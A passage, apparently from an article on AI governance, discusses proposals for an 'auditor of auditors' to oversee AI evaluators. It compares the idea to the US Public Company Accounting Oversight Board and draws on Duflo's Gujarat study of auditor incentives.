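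To check auditors' work, they mainly propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve its standards, and it could discipline bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. They also ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund published studies of audit quality. Several contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. These organizations might get more work if auditing grew, but they would also face the new supervision.

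The model for AI auditing is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It decides who can perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. If AI auditing copies only the oversight board, it will have the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements without random assignment, the combination that Duflo and colleagues expected to give auditors only weak reasons to be honest.
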